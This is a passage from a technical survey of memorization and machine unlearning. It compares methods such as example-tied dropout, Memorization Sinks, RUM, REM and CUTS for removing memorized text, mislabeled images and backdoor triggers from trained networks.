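Few real tasks have such a recognizable solution, and the location of memorized content seems to vary with the type of model. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports that in diffusion models, which generate images, the signals of memorization concentrate in a few early-layer attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the input. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) reports that in another kind of image generator, halving the weights of the 10 percent of neurons most associated with memorization cut the number of extractable training images from 75 to 13.

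### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Maini and colleagues changed the method so that the choice of neurons depends on the training image:

1. In each layer, the developer reserves a fraction of the neurons, p_gen, as shared neurons. These stay on for every image.
2. Each training image gets its own small, fixed set of the remaining neurons, whose size is set by a second fraction, p_mem. Sets for different images can overlap.
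3. Whenever an image comes up in training, the program switches on the shared neurons and that image's own set, and switches off the rest.
4. After training, the developer switches off every neuron that isn't shared.

The network trains on all the images and labels, and nobody has to know which labels are wrong. The shared neurons are meant to learn features common to many images, while the neurons tied to each image learn what is peculiar to it. The table gives the accuracy of the same trained network with the tied neurons on and off. "False labels" is the share of mislabeled training images to which the network gives the wrong label it was taught.

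| Data | Tied neurons | Clean training images | False labels | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | On | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | On | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | Off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | On | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | Off | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

The 3.1 percent for CIFAR-10 is close to what chance would produce. A network that is right on 82.7 percent of new images is wrong on 17.3 percent. If those errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, the network would match a random false label about 1.9 percent of the time. The shared neurons therefore seem to have kept almost nothing specific to the false labels.

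A smaller network would not have had the same effect. Ordinary dropout with 40 percent of the neurons active still fitted 99.5 percent of the false labels, and a network with 60 percent of its connections removed fitted 99.8 percent. With p_mem at 0.2, enlarging the shared part from 10 to 60 percent of each layer raised accuracy on clean training images from 86.9 to 95.0 percent, but it also raised the share of false labels the network kept from 2.8 to 6.9 percent. A larger shared part has more room for exceptions, whether they are correctly labeled or mislabeled.

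### The correct examples that are lost

On CIFAR-10, switching off the tied neurons made the network misclassify about 9 percent of the training images counted as correctly labeled, or roughly 4,000 images. Maini and colleagues found that most of these were ambiguous, unlike anything else in the data, or mislabeled in the original dataset. The method can't separate rare but correct examples from errors. If only one training image shows a frog from below, no other image trains the shared neurons to recognize it, so the network stores it in the tied neurons, as it would a frog labeled "ship", and deleting those neurons removes both.

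Test accuracy still rose by 3.4 points, but the network had learned from data with 10 percent false labels, so deletion removed many harmful memorized examples. On cleaner data, deletion could lower accuracy, because Feldman and Zhang found that highly memorized ImageNet photographs helped models classify new images. Average accuracy also hides losses on rarer kinds of image, since common kinds dominate a test set.

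Removing memorization neurons doesn't always hurt accuracy on rare groups, though. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) applied example-tied dropout to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train a network to recognize blond hair. Fewer than 1 percent of the training pictures show blond men, so a network can do well by associating blond hair with women and memorizing the exceptions. Removing relatively few neurons changed predictions for these men, as it did for mislabeled images. Yet deleting the tied neurons made the network better at classifying new pictures of blond men. On CelebA, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group was 75.6 percent, compared with 69.1 percent with ordinary training. On a language task using the pretrained model BERT, the method raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group from 66.4 to 70.3 percent.

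The two results are compatible because the training set contains 1,387 blond men. That is enough for shared neurons to learn what blond hair looks like on a man, if the network can't do the easier thing and memorize each photograph. A case that appears only once can only be memorized, so deletion mainly hurts performance on correct examples with nothing similar in the data.

### Random strings and natural text

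Random wrong labels are artificial exceptions. Language models usually recite ordinary prose, and memorizing it may draw on the same abilities they use to write. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared the memorization of ordinary and artificial text in a model with about 344 million weights. The training data contained 20,000 simple children's stories from the TinyStories collection, each used once, and 100 more that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. After training, the researchers used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated content, then switched those neurons off.

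Random strings were easier to remove than repeated stories. One method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output. It erased the strings with little damage to the model's predictions on new stories, but it was less effective on the repeated stories and did more damage. The other method, which learns a set of neurons to prune, was not very effective on either, and it also did more damage when removing the stories. During training, the model's errors on repeated and new stories fell together, so there was no separate stage of memorizing like the one that often occurs with false labels.

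The explanation is that memorized natural text is entangled with the model's general language abilities. A random string has little in common with other text, so the model needs separate mechanisms to store it. A story about a girl and a dog uses grammar and vocabulary that the model already handles, so small adjustments to existing mechanisms can be enough to store the exact words. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*. In models trained repeatedly on the same data, memorization appears to depend on recognizing patterns, much as generalization does.

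Ghosal and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a simple two-layer linear network. Training in such a network is known to favor, among all the solutions that fit the data, the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Suppose memorizing a text requires a total change of size Δ. Putting the whole change in a new direction, separate from everything else the network uses, adds Δ² to the sum. Spreading it equally over m directions, most of them already in use, adds about

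m · (Δ/m)² = Δ²/m,

plus terms that stay small as long as the existing weights are small. Spreading is cheaper, so training doesn't arrive at the separate solution, even though that one would be easy to delete. The proof depends on strong assumptions about the data and the network, and it shows only that entanglement can arise from ordinary training.

A more recent paper, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict this. It traced how much each weight in Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, had contributed to learning a sample of memorized passages. The contributions were spread through the whole model but strongest in the lower layers. In a model with one billion weights, setting well under 0.1 percent of them to zero, chosen for their influence, stopped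 it from reciting any of the sampled passages and barely changed its error on other text. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

This was a recitation test, in which one wrong token in 32 counts as failure. A model can fail it and still predict the passage far better than new text, which is what Ghosal and colleagues measured. Many recited passages also appear to depend on the same attention head, so disabling it may block recitation without erasing any particular passage. Eichin and colleagues ran no relearning test, and they write that the effect on the model's other predictions is unclear. Their results don't show whether the text was removed or only suppressed.

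### Why strict separation failed

If memorized text becomes entangled during training, a developer might keep it separate from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first tried the most direct method, called gradient masking or gradient routing. They divided the neurons in each feed-forward block into memorization neurons and general neurons, then masked the gradients so that repeated stories could change only the memorization neurons and all other text could change only the general ones.

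The model learned more slowly and ended up worse at predicting new stories, even with all its neurons in place. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, even though those stories were good examples of English.

Deleting the memorization neurons then made the model worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. The cause was co-adaptation, in which separately trained neurons come to depend on each other. The mask controlled which weights could change, but all the neurons still contributed to every output. In simplified form, the output for a text x is

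f(x) = W_gen · h_gen(x) + W_mem · h_mem(x),

where h_gen and h_mem are the activities of the two groups of neurons and W_gen and W_mem are their outgoing weights. When the model trains on ordinary text, only W_gen changes, but it changes so as to make the whole sum correct. Suppose the right score for the next word is 10 and the memorization neurons happen to add 2. The general neurons learn to supply 8, and deleting the memorization neurons leaves the score 2 short. Gradient masking for dangerous topics, as Shilov and colleagues use it, reduces this dependence by switching the reserved neurons off while the model trains on safe text.

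### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues settled on a method called Memorization Sinks (MemSinks), which adapts example-tied dropout to language models. Every training document gets an identifier, and the identifier determines which of the removable neurons, called sinks, are active when the model trains on that document. All copies of a document use the same set of sinks. In the TinyStories experiment, 70 percent of the neurons in each feed-forward block were shared and 30 percent were sinks, and 30 percent of the sinks were active for each document. There are far fewer sinks than documents, so each sink is active for many documents, but two different documents rarely have exactly the same set.

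This avoids both earlier problems. The shared neurons learn from every document, including the repeated ones. They can't come to depend on any particular sink, because most sinks are off at any moment.

Nothing prevents the shared neurons from memorizing as well, so the method relies on a difference in how quickly they forget. When a repeated story comes up, both the shared neurons and its sinks move toward reproducing it. Every other document then moves the active neurons somewhat away again. Let k be the number of times the story appears, N the number of training documents counting repeats, and p the share of other documents for which a given sink is active. If each appearance adds a and each other document takes away b, the amount stored is roughly

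- in the shared neurons: a·k − b·(N − k)
- in the sinks: a·k − b·p·(N − k)

The paper proves bounds of this general form for a simplified network. In the TinyStories data, a story with 128 copies faces interference from about 32,700 other documents in the shared neurons but only about 9,800 in a sink, so the sinks retain it better. Once they reproduce the story well, the model makes little error on it, and training puts little pressure on the shared neurons to learn it again. Training doesn't erode general features of English in the same way, because nearly every document reinforces them.

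The experiment's results fit this account. With its sinks deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than a model that had never seen the repeated stories. On the repeated stories, the ordinary model's error was close to zero, while the model with deleted sinks had roughly 66 percent of the error of a model that had not memorized them. Its error without sinks was rising late in training, which suggests that the shared neurons had learned some of the stories early on and were losing them. The separation broke down when each document activated 70 percent of the sinks instead of 30 percent, as the formula predicts for a large p.

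Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on one and two billion tokens. The data was mostly general web text, plus 5,000 repeated TinyStories documents. After ordinary training, the models had much lower error on those stories than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap in both models, and more when the stories were repeated 20 times. On new stories, the models did as well as or better than models that had seen each story only once. The method kept the benefit of repetition, but a substantial part of the memorization could remain in the shared neurons.

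The method also depends on recognizing copies. When the researchers gave some copies a wrong identifier in the small model, the method still worked with 10 percent of the identifiers wrong but worked much less well with 50 percent. In the larger experiments, the identifier was a hash, a number computed from all the tokens in a document. Changing one word gives a new hash and a different set of sinks, so edited copies, excerpts and reprints would count as unrelated documents. Liu and colleagues found that such near-copies accounted for much of the text that models still recited after exact copies had been deleted, so the error rate in web data could easily exceed 10 percent.

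The findings of Eichin and colleagues raise another doubt. MemSinks relies on other training data to erode memorized passages. In Pythia, other data continually eroded passages that occurred more than five times, but caused almost no erosion of memorized passages with five or fewer copies. If the same holds in a model with sinks, the shared neurons might keep rare passages, which are often the private ones. Erosion was also weaker in larger Pythia models. Ghosal and colleagues found that deletion did less damage in larger models, but they tested no model near the size of a commercial one. They also left open whether an attacker could still extract the text with carefully chosen prompts.

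### Separate sinks for every source

In their follow-up on extraction, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) assigned sinks to sources, such as articles or publishers, so that a developer can remove one source and keep the others. They trained a model with one billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly six million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks. To make the model forget an article, they run it with the sinks of the most similar other article.

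The test used fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the probability the model gave the correct answer with the probability it gave plausible wrong ones. Facts that appeared only in the forgotten article mostly disappeared, while facts that other articles also contained stayed. A third group of facts appeared in just one article but survived. A model retrained without the article also knew them, presumably because it could infer them from related material. On all three groups, the model's results were close to those of the retrained model. Two fine-tuning methods, however, destroyed facts in related articles about as fast as those in the target article.

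In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, assigning all the books to a single set of sinks. With those sinks off, prompts optimized to extract the books' text worked no better than on a model that had never seen the books. When both models were trained further on some of the text, the model with sinks recovered the rest no faster than the other model learned it. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books through fine-tuning recovered them within 10 training steps.

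These tests switched the sinks off but left their weights in place. Someone who downloaded such a model and knew the identifier could switch them on again, so for an open model the developer would have to set the weights to zero. If six million articles each use 100 of 8,000 sinks, about 75,000 articles share each sink, and zeroing one article's sinks would remove at least one sink from about 70 percent of the other articles. Losing one sink in 100 may be harmless, but the losses would add up over many deletion requests. The developer must also define the sources before training. If the sources are publishers, the developer can't later remove a single article's influence. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) applies a similar idea to image classifiers, using a separate memory from which a developer can delete the key for one training example.

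### Patterns that many examples share

Deleting one article does not remove facts that also appear in others. This is desirable for an encyclopedia, but it means that the method fails to remove an unwanted pattern that several articles share.

The 1,000 yellow-square images falsely labeled "truck" show why. Under example-tied dropout, each image has its own set of neurons, which could learn that the image is a truck. But the shared neurons are active for all 1,000 images, and each image pushes them toward the same rule, that a yellow square means "truck". The other images don't have the square, so they do little to weaken the rule. In the formula for the shared neurons, k is 1,000 for the rule, even though it is 1 for each image. The shared neurons therefore learn this rule along with the rules for recognizing real trucks, and it still works after the developer deletes the tied neurons. Schoepf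 and colleagues have measured this failure in image classifiers.

The Harry Potter experiment suggests an exception. The seven books share characters, places and events, and deleting the sinks removed knowledge of these even when questions were worded differently from the books. The whole pattern came from one source, so the same set of sinks was active whenever it came up. A developer who gave all 1,000 yellow-square images the same identifier might confine the backdoor the same way.

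To do that, the developer would have to find the images before training, and could then leave them out. Grouping is more useful for content that a developer wants in some versions of a model and not in others, such as a scientific subject. It could also help when a whole source later proves to be bad, provided the source had its own identifier from the start. If an attacker had spread the images over many sources, the images from each source would use different sinks but reinforce the same rule in the shared neurons. MemSinks tested a similar case by giving copies of the same story inconsistent identifiers, and the method was already weaker when half of the identifiers were wrong.

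## How removal methods compare on random and patterned errors

Two studies of image classifiers each compare several removal methods on the same networks and vary what has to be removed. In the first, the researchers sorted training images by memorization score and found that the least memorized ones hardly needed removing. In the second, they planted errors of varying regularity and found that a shared pattern often came back after correction. The results look contradictory because the two studies set different goals for a correction.

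### Forget sets sorted by memorization

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ranked the training images by memorization score. They made three forget sets of 3,000 images each, one with the lowest scores, one with the highest and one with the scores nearest to 0.5. They tried eight removal methods on each set.

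A method succeeded if it left the network behaving like one retrained without the forget set. To measure this, they used a "tug-of-war" score:

ToW = (1 − |a_F − a′_F|) · (1 − |a_R − a′_R|) · (1 − |a_T − a′_T|).

Here a is the accuracy of the corrected network and a′ is the accuracy of the retrained one. F, R and T stand for the forget set, the retain set and new test images. A score of 1 means the accuracies match on all three. A method scores lower if it forgets too little, forgets too much or damages the rest of the network.

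The table gives some of the scores for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning here means further training on the retain set alone. NegGrad+ combines that training with gradient ascent on the forget set. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. SalUn finds the weights that matter most to the forget set and trains only those weights on the forget images with random labels.

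| Method | Low memorization | Medium memorization | High memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |

Doing nothing works for the low-memorization images because the retrained network, which never trained on them, still classifies 99.7 percent correctly, close to the original network's 100 percent. SalUn lowers accuracy on these images to 81 percent, which Zhao and colleagues call overforgetting. On the high-memorization images, the retrained network is right only 23 percent of the time, so SalUn's aggressive relabeling helps. It lowers accuracy to 32 percent, while fine-tuning leaves it at 46 percent.

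Zhao and colleagues also tested entanglement, measured as how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the network's internal representations. Every method did worse when the overlap was high. Relabeling methods declined most, presumably because training the network to give a wrong answer for one image also changes its answers for similar images in the retain set. In the most extreme case, plain random relabeling fell from 0.767 to 0.443, while fine-tuning fell only from 0.952 to 0.908.

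In the second comparison, the highly entangled CIFAR-10 images also had much higher memorization scores, averaging 0.39, compared with 0.08 for the least entangled ones, so memorization may explain part of the difference. In the first comparison, the high-memorization forget set was the hardest for most methods even though it was the least entangled of the three, so entanglement doesn't explain that result.

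### Splitting one request into three

A real forget set would mix common and unusual examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm). The developer divides the forget set into groups of examples with similar memorization scores, chooses a method for each group and applies the methods one after another. Until a group is processed, it counts as part of the retain set.

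The test of RUM used a forget set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each level of memorization. The control split the same images into three random groups. L1-sparse, the only new method in this table, is fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes many weights toward zero.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | All at once | Three random groups | Three groups by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
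| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |
| Nothing, then fine-tuning, then SalUn | – | – | 0.965 |

The best result, a score of 0.965, came from leaving the low group alone, fine-tuning to remove the medium group and using SalUn on the high group. The best of the four methods scored 0.849 when applied to all three groups at once.

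Most of that gain comes from the split. Fine-tuning alone, applied to the three groups in turn, reached 0.937. Using a different method for each group added 0.028, which is within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues also picked the sequence using earlier results from the same dataset and type of network, which may have inflated its score. They left SCRUB out of this experiment, although it had scored higher than fine-tuning on the medium group.

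The split may help because later steps repair the damage from earlier ones. SalUn overforgets the low group at first, but accuracy on that group recovers while the network trains on the next two groups, because the low group's images resemble many others in the retain set.

On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best method for all three groups, scoring 0.986, 0.917 and 0.889 on images with low, medium and high memorization. SalUn, the best method for highly memorized images on CIFAR-10, scored only 0.538 on highly memorized images in CIFAR-100. Splitting the forget set into these groups still raised NegGrad+'s score from 0.861 to 0.921, but there was no reason to switch methods between groups. A rule such as "relabel highly memorized examples" therefore failed to carry over from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, even though both are collections of small images.

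In the 2026 benchmark of vision transformers by Zhao and colleagues, splitting a request into three groups by memorization also raised every method's tug-of-war score on CIFAR-100, for each of three transformer types. NegGrad+ gained the most on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that processes an image in small local windows, where its score rose from 0.851 to 0.975. It had the highest score on all three types. On a version of the score that checks whether an outsider can tell which images were in the training data, fine-tuning did better than NegGrad+ on one of the three. Method rankings from older image networks did not reliably hold for transformers. The benchmark used the same method for all three groups within each run, so it supports splitting a request by memorization but doesn't test whether each group needs its own method.

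Pretraining also changed how much there was to remove. When the researchers retrained an older network without its CIFAR-10 forget set, it classified about 50 percent of those images correctly. After the same treatment, a pretrained transformer classified 94 percent of its own forget set correctly because it already had good general features. On the harder CIFAR-100 images, that advantage mostly disappeared.

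### Regularity and discovery rate

All these forget sets were complete, meaning the developer knew every image whose influence had to be removed. Schoepf and colleagues varied both the discovery rate and the regularity of the errors. They recommend the C-score, computed within the corrupted data, as a formal measure of regularity.

They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images in one of three ways:

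- **Low regularity:** randomly chosen images get random wrong labels.
- **Medium regularity:** images from two classes swap labels, so that some cats become "dog" and some dogs become "cat".
- **High regularity:** images get a small visual trigger and the same false label.

For each kind of corruption, the experiments varied the discovery rate from 10 to 100 percent in steps of ten, which gave 30 tasks. After each correction, "healed" is the share of corrupted training images that the network classifies by their true labels, and "utility" is its accuracy on clean test images. The main score multiplies the two, so a method that fixes the errors but ruins the network scores poorly. A network at 90 percent on both would score 81 percent.

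### Why retraining brings a trigger back

Zhao and colleagues judge other methods against retraining. But retraining can fail completely when some errors in the data remain undiscovered, for example if the developer finds only 900 of the 1,000 yellow-square images falsely labeled "truck".

1. The developer deletes the 900 images and trains a new network on the rest, which still includes 100 with the square.
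2. Each of these 100 images links the square to "truck". No other image has a square, so nothing in the data contradicts the link, and the network learns it as a rule.
3. The developer tests the network on the 900 deleted images. It has never seen them, but they all have the square, so it calls them trucks. It does the same with any new picture that has the square.

Now suppose that the 1,000 errors are random wrong labels and the developer again finds and deletes 900. The 100 remaining errors have nothing in common, so the network has to memorize them one at a time. Memorizing one frog as a "ship" doesn't affect how it classifies the 900 deleted images. Those look like ordinary frogs, ships and horses, so the network classifies them correctly.

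If r is the discovery rate and a is the network's normal accuracy, retraining should heal about

- r · a of the random errors, and
- almost none of the trigger errors, until r is close to 1.

When r and a are both 0.9, finding most of the bad data removes 81 percent of the random errors but almost none of the trigger errors.

Schoepf and colleagues found that retraining followed this pattern, with larger and more sudden drops for more regular errors. Across all their methods, healing corrupted training images correlated almost perfectly with healing corrupted test images when the errors came from triggers. There was little correlation for random labels, as one would expect if each error affects only its own example.

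The number of leftover corrupted examples matters as well as their share. When the researchers corrupted only 100 images in a different collection, methods that reuse the training data could remove the trigger even when a smaller share of the corrupted images had been found. A model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a rule, though the researchers didn't try to find a general figure.

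Fine-tuning on the retain set has the same weakness as retraining, as do methods such as SCRUB that use the retain set to preserve accuracy. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing corrective methods deteriorate rapidly once the discovery rate falls below 80 percent.

### Where the specialized methods fail

The table gives averages over all 30 tasks for a ResNet-9, a small image network, at half its normal size. NPO (negative preference optimization) is a form of gradient ascent that compares the network with its starting point to limit the damage. REM is the method that Schoepf and colleagues propose.

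| Method | Healed | Utility | Healed × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0 | 88.0 | 50.1 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 49.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| No correction | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

Even without correction, the network classifies 35 percent of the corrupted images by their true labels because it is too small to memorize every random error. At full size it memorizes more of them, and the share falls to 15 percent.

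Example-tied dropout gives each training image its own removable neurons. It works on random labels but fails on triggers, because the shared neurons learn the trigger rule. It needs no list of errors, so the discovery rate doesn't affect it. Schoepf and colleagues then gave every corrupted image the same set of removable neurons during training, which did capture the trigger. But this required knowing all 1,000 corrupted images before training, which a real developer wouldn't.

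Potion, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It works on a trigger, which probably depends on a few weights. On random errors, average utility drops to 53 percent, probably because these errors are spread more widely and Potion has to weaken much of the network before accuracy on the forget set falls far enough.

Potion's performance is uneven across tasks. Its score of 36 is the average of healing times utility on each task, while multiplying its average healing by its average utility gives about 26. The difference means that Potion tends to do well on both measures or badly on both. Its low rank may also depend on the setup. In a second set of CIFAR-10 runs with smaller groups of removable neurons, Potion came second with 67.7, behind REM's 76.4.

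Gradient ascent also does worse on random errors than on patterned ones, and Schoepf and colleagues suggest the same cause. It still beats retraining on average, which surprised them because earlier comparisons had left it out as too weak. Gradient ascent never trains on the retain set, so it doesn't train the network again on the undiscovered errors in that set.

These averages depend on the choice of tasks. At nine of the ten discovery rates, some errors remain undiscovered, which makes retraining's average much worse. A developer who has found every error can ignore that average, because retraining would then give a clean network.

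### How REM works

When the developer hasn't found all the errors, using the retain set brings patterned errors back, and leaving it out damages the network. REM (Redirection for Erasing Memory) is a four-step method that uses the retain set but tries to steer the returning errors into neurons that the developer will delete.

1. **Expand.** The developer adds new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
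2. **Remove.** NPO trains the original neurons on the forget set alone until their accuracy on the false labels falls below 20 percent. This removes much of the unwanted behavior and also harms the rest of the network.
3. **Repair and redirect.** The enlarged network trains on all the data, including the forget set. The original neurons are active for every image, and each image also activates a random fifth of the new ones. Images in the forget set all activate the same fifth, so those neurons become a channel for the corruption. At the same time, NPO continues to push the corruption out of the original neurons.
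4. **Drop.** The developer deletes the new neurons and keeps the repaired original network.

In simplified form, training in the third step minimizes

L = L_redirect(all data; original and new neurons) − L_remove(forget set; original neurons only).

The first term rewards the enlarged network for fitting the data, including the false labels. The second term is subtracted, which penalizes the original neurons for fitting the forget set on their own. The easiest way to satisfy both terms is to store the corruption in the new neurons.

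Schoepf and colleagues tracked this on the trigger task with half the corrupted images discovered. At the start, the original network gave the false label to 99 percent of the corrupted images. After five passes through the data, the original neurons alone gave it to about 10 percent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. With the channel switched on, the network still gave the false labels.

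The developer doesn't know to assign the shared channel to undiscovered errors, so each one activates its own random fifth of the new neurons. Only about a fifth of the neurons it activates belong to the channel. REM does somewhat better when the developer knows about every corrupted image and assigns the channel to all of them.

Most of REM's improvement over NPO alone came from repairing the network while continuing to suppress the corruption. Redirection, which gives REM its name, accounts for only a small part of the gain. NPO with no repair scored 56.4. Repairing the network by ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, with NPO still running, raised the score to 69.8, and full redirection raised it to 73.4.

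### Whether one method for everything is enough

REM used the same settings for all 30 tasks. If such a method works everywhere, the developer doesn't need to know what kind of error is present. This is useful because someone who has found 20 bad examples may not recognize what they have in common. REM also scored highest on a vision transformer trained on house numbers, with 73.3, compared with 67.1 for gradient ascent and 56.4 for retraining, and it took about 11 percent of the original training time.

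But knowing whether errors are random can still help a developer choose between versions of REM. The version that starts from a network trained with example-tied dropout healed more of the less regular errors at low discovery rates, but its lower utility made it worse for regular errors and at high discovery rates.

Combining specialized tools also narrows the gap. Using example-tied dropout for random errors and then gradient ascent for patterned ones scored 65.8, well above either method alone. The fair test of matching would compare REM with the best specialized tool for each task, which the average scores don't show.

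REM performs less well on larger networks. It scored 59.7 on the full-size ResNet-9, still well ahead of retraining at 40.4. It needs the whole training set and at least some known errors, and it has the weaknesses of whatever method it uses in the removal step. Healing and utility also measure only behavior, so they can't show whether the original neurons have lost the trigger rule or only stopped expressing it.

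REM weakens the practical case for matching methods to error types, but it does not refute the premises behind matching. Schoepf and colleagues designed REM around the finding that regular and random errors return in different ways, and every other method in their comparison failed in some cases because of that difference.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

An image with a trigger has a memorization score near zero. It should be trivial to unlearn according to Zhao and colleagues' results, but Schoepf and colleagues found that retraining fails to remove this kind of error.

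Both results can be true because the scores measure the corrected network against different targets. Suppose the developer has found 100 of the 1,000 yellow-square images and does nothing. The original network calls 99 percent of those 100 images trucks, and a network retrained without them would still call 98 percent trucks. If the other accuracies match, the tug-of-war score is 0.99, almost perfect, even though only about 1 percent of the images are healed.

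Triantafillou and colleagues would use "untraining" for removing the influence of the listed examples (the forget set) and "unlearning" for removing the whole behavior. They point out that when the examples have very low memorization scores, untraining should leave the model as it is, while unlearning requires a large change. The two goals are the same when the forget set contains every example of the behavior.

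RUM would handle that last case wrongly. If the developer finds all 1,000 yellow-square images, retraining without them ends the behavior, so leaving the network unchanged is wrong by either standard and would have a tug-of-war score of about 0.02. But each image has a memorization score near zero, so RUM would put all of them in the group to leave alone. Leaving low-memorization images alone worked for Zhao and colleagues because theirs were ordinary images, with thousands of similar ones left in the retain set. It isn't safe when the network learned its behavior on each image in the forget set mainly from the others in that set.

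The right test also depends on the goal. For a privacy request, a developer can check whether an outsider can tell that the deleted examples were in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that a model can pass this check and still keep the unwanted behavior. Memorization scores can help a developer decide how much work each example in a privacy request needs, but a single example's score is little help with an unwanted behavior, for which regularity and discovery rate are better guides.

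### Subtracting the corruption from the weights

REM assumes that the developer still has the training data. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume that it is gone and that the developer knows only what kind of corruption to expect. Their method, called CUTS, makes the problem worse and then reverses the change:

1. The developer collects a small set of new images and corrupts them in the suspected way, for example by adding the trigger and the false label.
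2. The developer fine-tunes the corrupted network on these images, which strengthens the unwanted behavior.
3. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a direction of change, τ = θ_worse − θ_corrupted.
4. The developer moves the original weights the other way, to θ_corrected = θ_corrupted − c·τ.

The number c sets the strength of the correction. For a trigger, the developer uses the smallest value at which no more than 1 percent of the new images still get the false label. With random label noise, there is no single behavior to check, so the method uses the value at which images with similar internal representations most often get the same answer.

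CUTS worked well on pretrained networks for both kinds of error. Random wrong labels on 60 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images reduced test accuracy to 51.9 percent, and CUTS raised it to 91.8 percent. Training on only the correctly labeled images would have given 98.4 percent. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. For triggers, the score was accuracy multiplied by the share of triggered images that did not receive the false label. CUTS averaged 90.3 and Potion 54.5, compared with 94.5 for clean training.

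Fine-tuning on a small set of clean images, a simpler method than CUTS, gives the most useful comparison for matching methods to errors. It did better than CUTS on the random label noise in CIFAR-10, reaching 94.2 percent. On the same kind of network, it did nothing against triggers, a patterned error, and the attack still worked every time. The random false labels had damaged the network's answers to ordinary images, so training on clean images could correct them. None of the clean images contained the trigger, so training on them didn't contradict the trigger rule.

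CUTS also seems to be a candidate for a universal method, but its success on label noise is harder to explain because the new images have nothing in common with the particular errors that the network memorized. Mozafari and colleagues argue that fitting corrupted labels moves the weights in a shared direction that is largely separate from the direction of useful learning. If they are right, random errors share some structure in the weights that they lack in the data. Their tests suggest that this separation depends on pretraining. CUTS recovered an average of about 69 percent of the accuracy lost to label noise in pretrained networks, compared with 35 percent in networks that started from random weights.

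The method can also remove correct exceptions. As the researchers increased c, the supposedly clean training images on which the model's answers changed first were often mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual. The developer must also guess the corruption correctly. On Clothing1M, a collection with naturally occurring label errors, the researchers assumed random noise and gained 2.8 percentage points, while fine-tuning on clean labels gained 5.2. For a backdoor, the developer must already know the trigger to put it on the new images.

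### What a forget set alone can't provide

Some methods, including plain gradient ascent, use only the trained model and the examples to forget. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that no such method can match retraining in every case.

A very simple learner shows why. Given numbers labeled positive or negative, it stores the smallest number labeled positive as its threshold. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. The learner stores 3 in both cases. After a request to delete the example at 3, retraining would give 5 on the first dataset and 8 on the second. But the unlearning method receives only the stored 3 and the request to delete it, so it has to produce the same output, or the same random mixture of outputs, for both datasets. This can't be close to both 5 and 8.

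The general proof extends the example to K datasets that give the same model and need K clearly different models after the same deletion. Let ε be the largest permitted gap between the unlearned and retrained models, on a scale similar to the one in the definition of approximate unlearning. To stay within ε of every correct answer, the method must give each one a probability of at least about e^(−ε). The K probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

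K · e^(−ε) ≤ 1, and therefore ε ≥ log K.

In this simplest version, the retrained models almost never overlap. The guarantee gets worse as the number of datasets a model fails to distinguish grows.

A model can avoid the problem by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more for the threshold learner, using 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible positions. In their construction, an ordinary threshold carries about 10 bits of information about the data, while a model that supports nearly exact deletion of any 100 examples would need about 1,000. Ordinary training discards most of that information because the model doesn't need it to make predictions.

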